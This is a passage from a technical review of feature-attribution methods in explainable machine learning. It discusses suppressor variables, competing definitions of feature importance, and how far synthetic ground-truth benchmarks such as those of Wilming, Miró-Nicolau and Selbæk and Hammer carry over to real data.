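| Pattern | 0 |
| M-plot | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |

Permutation importance is the rise in squared error after shuffling a feature's values. Pattern is the covariance between a feature and the prediction. An M-plot shows the average prediction among rows with a given value of the feature, and FIRM is the standard deviation of that average. The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which is incorrect because a linear model has a constant slope. The table gives the correct expression.

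Pattern, M-plots and FIRM give x₂ zero credit because they measure how the prediction varies with x₂ across the rows of the dataset. A heavier truck raises both the loaded and the empty weight, so the predicted cargo stays the same on average. Interventional Shapley values and partial dependence change x₂ while x₁ keeps its own distribution. This is like entering a heavier empty weight while keeping the loaded weight the same, which changes the prediction.

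Conditional Shapley values also give the suppressor credit, although Chen and colleagues call them true to the data. Learning x₂ first does not change the expected prediction, but learning it after x₁ usually does. The older Shapley values based on R² also give x₂ credit if the analyst fits a new model for each set of features. In the truck example, R² is 0.5 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1 with both, so x₂ gets 0.25.

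Wilming and colleagues warn that keeping only the top-ranked features would not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of x₁. This is a problem for gradients because they depend on units, so recording x₂ in tonnes instead of kilograms multiplies its weight by a thousand. Interventional Shapley values do not depend on units. In this example, the suppressor's average absolute Shapley value is always smaller than that of x₁, and in the setting above it is about half as large.

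### A benchmark with 64 features

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2022) tested whether methods could distinguish suppressors from informative features in larger tables. The benchmark has 64 features, arranged in an 8 × 8 grid so that attributions can be viewed as pictures. Each row is a weighted sum of three parts: the class (+1 or −1) times a fixed pattern **a**, a random distractor unrelated to the class times a fixed pattern **d**, and noise correlated across all 64 features. The weight on the class part sets the strength of the signal. Pattern **a** puts the class signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and **d** puts the distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. A classifier can use the upper-right features to remove the distractor from the upper-left ones.

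Under one proposed criterion, a feature can be important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. The ground truth therefore includes the features where **a** is not zero and excludes the right half of the grid.

For each of five signal strengths, the researchers generated 100 tables of 1,000 rows and trained linear classifiers on 800 rows of each. Accuracy on the other 200 rows ranged from 50% with no signal to nearly 100% with the strongest signal. They compared the classifiers' weights with about a dozen explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP that allows for correlation, permutation importance and Pattern.

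They used two scores. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen important feature gets a larger absolute attribution than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so random attributions score 0.5. The second is the share of features above a threshold that are important, with the threshold set so that at least 90% of the unimportant features fall below it. Missing an important feature hardly lowers the second score, which is appropriate because a good classifier need not use them all.

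LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median AUROC of about 0.6, even with a strong signal. SHAP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two neural-network methods derived from Pattern scored almost perfectly at the strongest signal. Permutation importance gave much less credit to the lower-left features, which contain the signal without the distractor, than to the upper-right features, which contain the distractor without the signal.

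The best methods calculate almost the same thing as the ground truth. A nearly perfect classifier's predictions almost always match the outcome, so a feature's covariance with the predictions shows whether the feature is associated with the outcome. An analyst could get the same result from the outcome column without training a model. Wilming and colleagues say that this covariance is enough for the best possible performance on their data. They also found that the two neural-network methods gave single-row explanations that closely matched the average over all rows and barely resembled the row itself.

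The low scores have a similar limitation, because a method that reported the classifier's exact weights would lose points for the upper-right features, even though the classifier needs them. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method finds features associated with the outcome, not how well it describes the classifier. Wilming and colleagues also say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

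### The argument for giving suppressors zero

Haufe and colleagues use these results to argue that popular attribution methods are unfit for their usual purposes. Their argument has five steps:

1. People use attributions to diagnose models and data, to make scientific discoveries and to decide what to change.
2. All three uses assume that a feature with a non-zero attribution has a statistical association with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property.
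3. The best possible model may give weight to a feature without such an association.
4. Popular methods report that weight as importance.
5. A non-zero attribution therefore does not establish an association, and the methods cannot reliably serve the three uses.

The third and fourth steps follow from the calculations above, so the argument depends on the second step. Haufe and colleagues support it with examples of how people use explanations. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis if the explanation highlights tissue that looks cancerous, and dismiss the model if the explanation highlights something unrelated to cancer. In the blood pressure example, a doctor who sees that age is important might reject a good model or conclude that age is linked to the disease. The business papers that treated attributions as findings about the data also inferred a link from a feature's importance to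 the model.

They add that nobody can interpret a model's weights without knowing how the features are related. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the weights 1 and −1 can mean that the model combines two separate pieces of evidence. In the truck example, the same weights mean that the model removes noise. This applies even to a linear model with two features, so replacing a complicated model with a readable one does not solve the problem. Removal tests don't detect the problem either, because accuracy falls when the model loses the suppressor.

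### The argument for giving them credit

The simplest argument for giving x₂ credit is that the model uses it. The two trucks both weigh 20 tonnes loaded, but one weighs 8 tonnes empty and the other 12, so the model predicts 12 tonnes of cargo for the first and 8 for the second. Since x₁ is the same for both, an explanation that gives x₂ no credit can't account for the difference. If a clerk enters an empty weight that is 2 tonnes too high, the prediction will be 2 tonnes too low.

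Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications, because the goal is usually to explain the model. On this view, the attribution is correct, and the mistake is reading it as a fact about the outcome. A clearer label would correct that mistake without hiding an input the model depends on.

One can also argue for crediting suppressors when the goal is to learn about the data. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes that a feature should have zero importance if and only if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. This proposal is based on the widely shared idea that a feature matters if predictions get worse without it. In the truck example, removing x₂ raises the best possible squared error from 0 to ½, so the rule requires crediting the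 suppressor.

The two definitions agree about pure noise but differ in other cases.

| Feature | Associated with the outcome on its own? | Informative once the others are known? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | no | yes |
| Either input of an XOR | no | yes |
| Unused feature correlated with one in the formula | yes | no |
| Independent noise feature | no | no |

Haufe and colleagues' property forbids credit wherever the middle column is "no". Reyero Lobo and colleagues' rule requires credit wherever the last column is "yes" and forbids it everywhere else. An attribution method can't satisfy both for a suppressor, because the property forbids credit and the rule requires it.

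XOR is a serious problem for the statistical association property. The two inputs together determine the outcome completely, yet under this property neither may receive credit. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in some non-linear tasks the useful information lies in the dependencies between features, and they leave a suitable definition to future work.

The disagreement is partly about what a score should measure. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes a feature's association with the outcome from its association given other features. It shows that non-zero permutation importance does not imply that a feature is associated with the outcome unless the features are independent given the outcome. The truck example does not meet this condition because loaded weight still rises with empty weight among trucks with the same cargo.

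### Separating suppressors from causes

One score per feature can't show whether the feature is useful alone or only in combination. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) therefore splits a feature's importance into what it predicts alone, what it adds through interactions, and what it adds or loses through dependence on other features. The truck's empty weight explains 0% of the variance alone and adds 50% through dependence. An XOR input also predicts nothing alone, but it contributes through the interaction.

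This split still can't distinguish a suppressor from a cause whose effect another feature hides. In one of König and colleagues' examples, a student's exam score is 4 points for doing the homework plus 2 for attending a review session. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of those who do the homework attend, compared with three quarters of those who don't. Students therefore average 3 points whether or not they attend. Although attending adds two points to a student's score, attendance alone predicts nothing and contributes 25% of the variance through dependence, the same pattern as the truck's empty weight.

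Attendance is not fully independent of the score, because the averages match but the distributions differ. It would be fully independent if the features were normally distributed, with the same formula and correlation. Wilming and colleagues recognise that effects can cancel in this way but consider such cases largely irrelevant in practice. König and colleagues found a similar cancellation in real wine data, where sugar and density are positively correlated but have opposite effects on predicted quality. These effects cancel out unless the model has both features.

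Recent work by critics of suppressor attribution also goes beyond single-feature associations. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) develops a remedy for suppressor attribution in non-linear models. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) group it with methods that relate each feature to the outcome separately. They argue that such methods miss information that features provide only together, and they use causal knowledge instead.

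Their main example simulates a blood test for diabetes after patients have ignored an instruction to skip breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

Carbohydrates are in grams, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is independent of diabetes. But among patients with a glucose reading of 120, the probability of diabetes is about 74% for those who ate 20 grams of carbohydrates and 0.5% for those who ate 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. This inference from the test result is sound, but a user could easily mistake it for a health benefit of a large breakfast.

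The new method, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set their values from outside. Setting the glucose reading cuts its connection to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast provides no information about the disease and receives zero credit. The correction for breakfast counts towards glucose instead. In a second simulation, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values make a high index look protective once glucose and average blood sugar are known. With cc-Shapley, the sign is positive again.

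The method requires a causal graph, which analysts often lack, and two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features. Its values may not add up to the prediction. Most importantly for this dispute, it explains how the features relate to the outcome, so a developer could not tell from its zero for breakfast whether a particular trained model uses breakfast.

### Debugging, biomarkers and advice

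A developer looking for a faulty input or an unused column needs to know that the model uses the suppressor, and Haufe and colleagues accept this purpose. But an attribution alone doesn't show whether that use is a problem. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of image models, points out that a model can use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or only to remove unwanted variation, and that attributions alone can't distinguish the two. A model that relies on the shortcut can fail when the watermark disappears, but one that only removes noise may still work. For example, if the company weighs cargo without a truck, x₂ is 0 and x₁ − x₂ is still correct.

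The difference matters when auditors check a model for discrimination. In an example from Wilming and colleagues, a disease marker has different normal levels in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. If an auditor saw that sex received credit and removed sex from the model, the model would rely on the uncorrected marker, and its predictions would then differ by sex. In the truck example, the prediction x₁ − x₂ has no correlation with x₂, while the best prediction without x₂ has a correlation of 0.71 with it.

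Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that an explanation method highlights and that are also statistically associated with the outcome. This would remove suppressors, but also the inputs of an XOR. For debugging, it is safer to report the attribution and the association side by side.

For biomarkers, the answer depends on how doctors will use them. A substance meant to indicate a disease by itself must be associated with the disease, so giving credit to a suppressor would be misleading. But leaving the suppressor out of a test that combines several measurements makes the test less accurate. In the example above, a laboratory would want to record the patient's sex even though sex is not a marker of the disease.

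Neither kind of credit is a sound basis for advising a person what to change. Wilming and colleagues found that the smallest change that would reverse their classifier's decision alters both x₁ and x₂. But changing either feature leaves the true outcome as it was, because the outcome affects x₁ and not the reverse. Similarly, treating a symptom may not cure the disease. Haufe and colleagues say that a statistical association is necessary but not sufficient for choosing what to change. It may not always be necessary, though. In the review session example, students who attend score no higher on average than those who don't, but a student who wants a better score should still go.

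## How far can results on synthetic data be trusted elsewhere?

A synthetic test measures an explanation method under one definition of ground truth, on one kind of table and for one kind of model. Changing any of these can alter which method does best. AGOP-IxG led its synthetic tests but came last on a real income table. In XAI-Bench, however, the four best methods kept their order on simulated wine data. XAI-Units showed that a method can score differently even on two networks that give the same output for every possible row.

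### A small step favours gradients

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six explanation methods on a table with three features. Each feature takes one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_1}{2}\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{2}\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_3}{2}\right) > 0.6.$$

The formula comes from Cortez and Embrechts' 2013 tests. The researchers trained a neural network on about 4 million rows, and it classified the test rows almost perfectly. There are only about 1.03 million different rows, so most of the test rows probably also appeared in the training data. This overlap doesn't invalidate the ground truth, which comes from the network's behaviour.

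The true importance of a feature is the fall in the network's output f when that feature drops by one level (h = 0.01) and the others stay the same. The altered row is also on the grid, so the test avoids the impossible rows that are a problem for most removal tests. The exception is a feature already at 0, which has no lower level, and about 3% of the possible rows have at least one such feature.

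For a smooth function, a Taylor expansion shows what this importance measures:

$$g_i = f(x) - f(x - h\,e_i) = h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{h^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} + \dots$$

Here eᵢ changes only feature i. Because h is small, the first term usually dominates, so gᵢ is close to the slope times 0.01. The similarity score adds up the smaller of the true and the reported importance for each feature. Rescaling both lists to add up to 1 gives the score a maximum of 1 and removes the factor h, leaving each feature's share of the total slope. The plain gradient method reports the sizes of the slopes, so it calculates almost exactly what the test treats as correct.

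| Method | Similarity to ground truth | What it measures in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.980 | slope at the row |
| LORE | 0.784 | importance in a decision tree fitted near the row |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | contribution compared with an all-zero row |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | contribution compared with an all-zero row |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | contribution compared with an all-zero row |
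| LIME | 0.560 | effect of setting features to zero |

A method can score badly here without making any mistake. Suppose a model outputs the weighted sum of sines without applying the threshold, and the row is (0.9, 0.4, 0.2). The next table gives each feature's share of the total importance.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Similarity to one-level drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-level drop | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1 |
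| Slope | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Exact Shapley value, zero baseline | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The feature x₁ is near the top of its sine curve, so it has added the most to the output, but a small change in it now makes little difference. Which method scores higher therefore depends on how far the tester lowers each feature. If the tester lowered each one to 0 instead of by one level, the exact Shapley values would score 1 and the slopes 0.47.

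The tabular test adapts an earlier one on pictures of birds, where the tester removes a whole part, such as the beak. With black-and-white pictures, the gradient's similarity score was only 0.378. On a second measure it scored 0.500, the same as a random explanation, while LIME scored 0.932. The gradient may have scored poorly because it describes the effect of small changes and removing a beak is a large one, but pictures also differ from tables in many other ways.

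The tabular ranking shows that the gradient software returned the network's slopes. It also supports using gradients to estimate how much the prediction would fall if a feature were slightly lower, but it provides no evidence that gradients are better than SHAP at explaining why an applicant's score differs from the average. The evidence about small changes is also limited, because the formula's output rises with every feature. If a feature lowered the output, its true importance would be negative, but this version of the gradient method reports only absolute values.

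Independent testers can also choose a definition that favours one method, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did even though they were not promoting a method of their own. They interpreted their results as support for a "no free lunch" theorem that no explanation method is best for every task. But the methods would have scored differently even if each had estimated its own quantity without error. A tester could separate the effect of estimating different quantities from that of estimation error by also scoring each method against an exact calculation of the quantity it estimates.

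### Dependent features can reverse a ranking

Selbæk and Hammer's test rebuilds a model's predictions by adding up the features' curves. They ran it on 9 synthetic designs and 13 real tables with four types of model. The score is R² on new rows, where 0 means the rebuilt predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

According to their theorem, no other sum of single-feature curves comes closer to the model than partial dependence when the features are independent. Write the centred curve for feature j as

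$$c_j(x_j) = E\bigl[f(x_j, X_{-j})\bigr] - E\bigl[f(X)\bigr],$$

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features. The proof has two steps:

1. When the features are independent, fixing feature j doesn't change the distribution of the others. The curve therefore shows the average prediction among real rows with that value of feature j.
2. Subtract the average prediction and all the curves from f. The remainder averages zero at every value of every single feature, so no function of one feature can predict any part of it.

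The first step fails when features are dependent. Let f = x₁x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The partial dependence curves are still flat, so they reproduce none of the model's variance. But the two features usually have the same sign in the data, and the average prediction among rows with the same x₁ is 0.5x₁². The best pair of single-feature curves reproduces 64% of the variance.

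SHAP captures much of this. The interventional Shapley value of x₁ is (x₁x₂ − 0.5)/2 on each row. Averaging over rows with the same x₁ gives the curve 0.25(x₁² − 1), and the SHAP curves for x₁ and x₂ together reproduce 55% of the variance. The x₁ curve is still a poor guide to what x₁ does, because it is U-shaped, while the model's response to x₁ is a straight line at any fixed x₂.

The results fit the theorem. SHAP scored lower than partial dependence on all five designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005. On the 13 real tables, SHAP averaged 0.798, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540, and SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of them.

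Two further results make SHAP's lead on real data less impressive. When Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each curve by a fitted factor, SHAP rose to 0.823 and partial dependence to 0.805, which cut the gap from 0.096 to 0.018. So the two methods differed mainly in the size of the effects they estimated, and much less in the shapes of their curves. The researchers also built curves by simply averaging the model's predictions over rows with similar feature values. These curves scored 0.781 after the same rescaling, so most of the score could be reached without an explanation method.

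The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values also made almost no difference. For tree models, switching TreeSHAP from the first to the second changed the score by 0.0004. In other tests, that choice probably explains why SHAP and SHAPR swapped places.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the change in ranking between the two sets of data to dependence between features. That is plausible, but all the tables with independent features were synthetic and all those with dependent features were real. The two sets also differ in their noise, the shapes of their distributions and the relationships the models had to learn. Selbæk and Hammer also used synthetic designs with correlated features, which could separate these causes, but in a different experiment that did not compare SHAP with partial dependence.

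That experiment measured how much the fitted factors improved partial dependence. With independent features, the improvement was within 0.4% of zero for three of the four types of model, and slightly negative for random forests. With a correlation of 0.85, the improvement was 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, but only 7.1% for boosted trees and 3.9% for random forests. This is good evidence that correlation damages partial dependence by an amount that depends on the type of model.

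The researchers suggest, but did not test, that partial dependence evaluates the models on unrealistic rows, where smooth models can return extreme values. Tree models' predictions stay within the range they learned. If the suggestion is right, a ranking based on random forests may not hold for neural networks trained on the same table.

An analyst can run the same check on a real table. If the fitted factors produce a large improvement, results from tests with independent features may not apply to that table. A small improvement is less informative for tree models, which improved little even at a correlation of 0.85.

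The choice of real tables also limits the findings. Selbæk and Hammer excluded tables in which more than 60% of the columns had only two values, including German Credit. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence for how the methods would perform on a loan table made up mostly of categories. They also removed a table of telescope data because partial dependence did so badly on one model that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed evidence for their own argument.

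Software details can also reverse a result. The standard LIME library stores its coefficients for a regression model under two labels, one of them with the signs reversed. Selbæk and Hammer found during development that reading the more obvious label reversed every local explanation. A benchmark with this mistake would make LIME appear to fail, and testing more tables would not correct the error.

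### Testing the measures used on real data

On real data, testers usually rely on quality measures that need no ground truth. Selbæk and Hammer ran their test with deliberately damaged explanations on six of these measures. They added random noise to the curves from an explanation of a real table, scaling the noise to each curve's variation. In another version, they shuffled each curve's values, so that a high income might receive the effect of a low one. A sound measure should rate the original explanation above the damaged one. The table shows how often each measure did so, compared with 50% for guessing.

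| Measure | Light noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged version a better score. Both metrics favor explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features, and noise tends to enlarge some features' effects and shrink others. Infidelity detected heavy noise but not shuffling, which leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged.

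The proposed measure, rebuilding the predictions, did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and the small difference could be due to chance. Selbæk and Hammer point out that their test damages curves, while several of the measures use attributions calculated from those curves. Damaging the attributions directly might change the ranking of the measures.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a measure gives better scores to correct explanations. Max-sensitivity, for example, checks how much an explanation changes when the row changes slightly, so it easily detects a curve made jagged by noise. But an explanation that returned the same numbers for every row would get a perfect score. The original explanations may also be wrong, since nobody knows the correct ones for these tables. Failing the test is more informative, because a measure that scores shuffled effects better than the original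 ones can't be used to confirm a synthetic ranking on real data.

### Where synthetic tables differ from real ones

In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) directly measure the gap. They trained a neural network to estimate Shapley values from a table and a model's predictions, without access to the model. All the training tables were synthetic. For each one, they drew a random causal graph, passed noise through it to produce the columns, trained a small neural network on the table and calculated that network's Shapley values.

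The estimates were consistently good on new tables from the same generator but got worse as the number of features grew. On 11 real tables with a random forest model, the correlation with the SHAP values ranged from 0.098 to 0.897. Fonseca and Stoyanovich then compared the real tables with 500 synthetic ones.

| Property | Synthetic tables | Real tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between features, ignoring sign | 0.140 | 0.272 |
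| Strongest correlation in the table | 0.385 | 0.607 |
| Skewness, mean | 0.911 | 2.347 |
| Skewness, median | 0.704 | 0.977 |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Incomes, for example, are usually skewed because a few people earn far more than the rest. The gap is much smaller for the median than for the mean, so a few extremely skewed tables account for most of the gap in the mean.

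The researchers suggest that these mismatches help explain the weaker results on real data, but the individual tables don't show a clear pattern. Flags had the worst result even though its average correlation of 0.151 is the closest to the synthetic average, while Banknote Authentication had the best result with an average correlation of 0.426. The number of features (ten in Flags, four in Banknote Authentication) predicted accuracy much better, with a rank correlation of −0.83. This pattern also has exceptions, since the correlation with SHAP was only 0.32 on census data with four features. A generator that matched the average correlation and skewness of real tables might therefore still miss whatever causes the errors.

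The gap between synthetic and real-data performance is probably larger for ExplainerPFN than for SHAP or LIME. ExplainerPFN was trained on synthetic tables, so it can learn patterns peculiar to them, while SHAP applies the same calculation to any model it can query. ExplainerPFN also can't be perfectly accurate without access to the model, because different models can make the same predictions on a dataset and have different Shapley values. The results are better evidence that the synthetic tables are unrepresentative than that SHAP becomes less accurate on real data.

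### Building a known answer into realistic data

Moustafa keeps the ground truth exact but does not use realistic features. All 48 features come from a multivariate normal distribution, without the categorical or skewed columns of a real table. The rules are more varied, and one calculates the impedance of an electrical circuit. The recorded ground truth describes the data, so it may not match what a trained model does. A preliminary comparison of LIME with Anchor, a method that explains predictions with if-then rules, suggested that accuracy depends on how complex the table is, but Moustafa gives no figures.

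In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), Islam, Weber and colleagues started with records of 7.6 million European flights, with 42 features and take-off delay as the value to predict. They grouped similar flights into six clusters with different average delays, picked 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 altered copies of each flight, giving 180,000 rows.

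The researchers made the copies by adding normally distributed noise to the continuous features of real rows. They left the categorical features unchanged so that airport codes would still fit the other values. On the scale that XAI-Bench used for its simulated wines, the copies' continuous features differed from the real ones by about 0.10 on average, half as much as the simulated wines differed from real wines. The low figure is unsurprising, since the copies are real rows with small changes.

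The delays are less realistic. Each copy's delay is a random value within its cluster's range. The features can help identify the cluster, but within a cluster they have no relation to the delay. The table therefore has no formula that would give a tester the correct attributions.

Islam and colleagues use a substitute called AddCBR as their reference. They first train boosted trees on the synthetic table and take the model's overall importance weight for each feature, ωⱼ. They then predict a row's delay, ŷ, by averaging the delays of three similar rows, and divide the prediction among the features:

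$$\phi_j = \hat y\,\frac{x_j\omega_j}{\sum_k x_k\omega_k}.$$

If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the values are 10 and 5, and the predicted delay is 16 minutes, AddCBR attributes 12 minutes to the first feature and 4 to the second. These attributions add up to the prediction, but they can be wrong about the model. Suppose the second feature is spare time at the gate, and the model predicts shorter delays when there is more of it. AddCBR would still show spare time adding 4 minutes to the delay, because importance weights are never negative. Recording spare time in hours instead of minutes would divide its value by 60 and make its attribution much smaller, even though the boosted trees' predictions and importance weights would stay the same.

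To check AddCBR, the researchers multiplied feature values by two to six and measured the change in the boosted trees' predictions. Changing the five top-ranked features moved the predictions by 27.0% on average, compared with 15.9% for the five lowest-ranked. This gives some support to the ranking, but not to the sizes or signs of the attributions, so if SHAP disagrees with AddCBR on a flight, SHAP may be right.

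A third option is to keep the real features and write a new formula for the outcome. Donnelly and colleagues did this with court and credit records, and Chen and colleagues with gene measurements. The features keep their real correlations, categories and odd values, and the tester still knows how they produce the outcome. But the tester no longer knows the exact distribution of some features given others, so the tester has to estimate conditional Shapley values. Tests based on interventional values are largely unaffected, because those values need only the model and rows from the table. The invented formula may also be much simpler than the real relationship, and models trained on its outcomes may be easier to explain.

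### What a few functions can establish

A test on a few functions can't guarantee results for all the functions that a model might learn. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline or average prediction, and the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

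The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near a row, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the prediction. It assumes the model could be any member of a fairly flexible class, such as ordinary neural networks. In the worst case, no rule that answers such a question from the attributions alone can do better than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the row be x = 1, and compare the models

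$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the row, so the feature's attribution must be 1 in both cases. But the slope at the row is 1 for f and −1 for g. Suppose a rule outputs "raising x raises the prediction" with probability p when the attribution is 1. It is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g, so its average accuracy across the two models is 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models also exist when there are many features.

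Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline recovers the slope exactly for every linear formula, but it gives the wrong sign for g. Testing more linear formulas would not reveal this failure. To apply the rule to a new model, a tester would need evidence that the model is close to linear between the baseline and the row.

The theorem describes the worst case and gives no estimate of how often models trained on real tables behave like g. It also doesn't contradict tests that compare SHAP software with exact Shapley values, since the correct value in the example is 1 for both models. Software can calculate attributions accurately for every model while users still draw false conclusions from them. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they don't generally add up to the change in the prediction. A gradient would distinguish f from g, which is also why gradients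 had such an advantage in the test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concerned a small change near the row.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then, where possible, querying the model directly. Computing the ground truth in the three-feature test takes only four predictions per row, one for the original row and one for each lowered feature. An analyst with access to a real model could compare predictions in the same way without an explanation method, as long as the altered rows are realistic.

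### Does a correct explanation help anyone?

An explanation that matches a formula has correct numbers under one definition, but none of the formula-based tests measures whether a person can use them. Selbæk and Hammer give the example of a method that spreads its information over forty features. It could score well when their procedure adds up all the effects, but it would be useless to a practitioner.

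Some evaluations try to account for this by rewarding short explanations. Moustafa proposes a score, where lower is better, that combines the average number of features in an explanation, C, with the percentage of rows the method manages to explain, V:

$$\sqrt{(100-V)^2 + C^2} - 1.$$

A method that names one feature on every row gets the best possible score of 0, even if it always names the wrong one, so Moustafa combines this score with a separate one for accuracy. But in the combined score, listing ten features instead of one counts about as much as failing on 10% of the rows, and only a study of users could show whether that is reasonable.

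A more direct approach is to give people explanations and ask them to predict the model's output on new rows. Selbæk and Hammer describe their procedure as an automated version of this test. Their procedure is cheaper and more consistent than a study with people, but it measures only what a fixed calculation can extract from an explanation, whereas people may overlook a small effect, misread a negative sign or fail to add up a dozen contributions.

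Synthetic data could make user studies more informative. A tester could give one group the correct attributions, a second group deliberately wrong ones and a third group only the predictions, then ask all three to identify a faulty model. If the first group did no better than the third, inaccurate attributions could not be the reason. The result would apply only to that task, and not, for example, to advising a rejected applicant.
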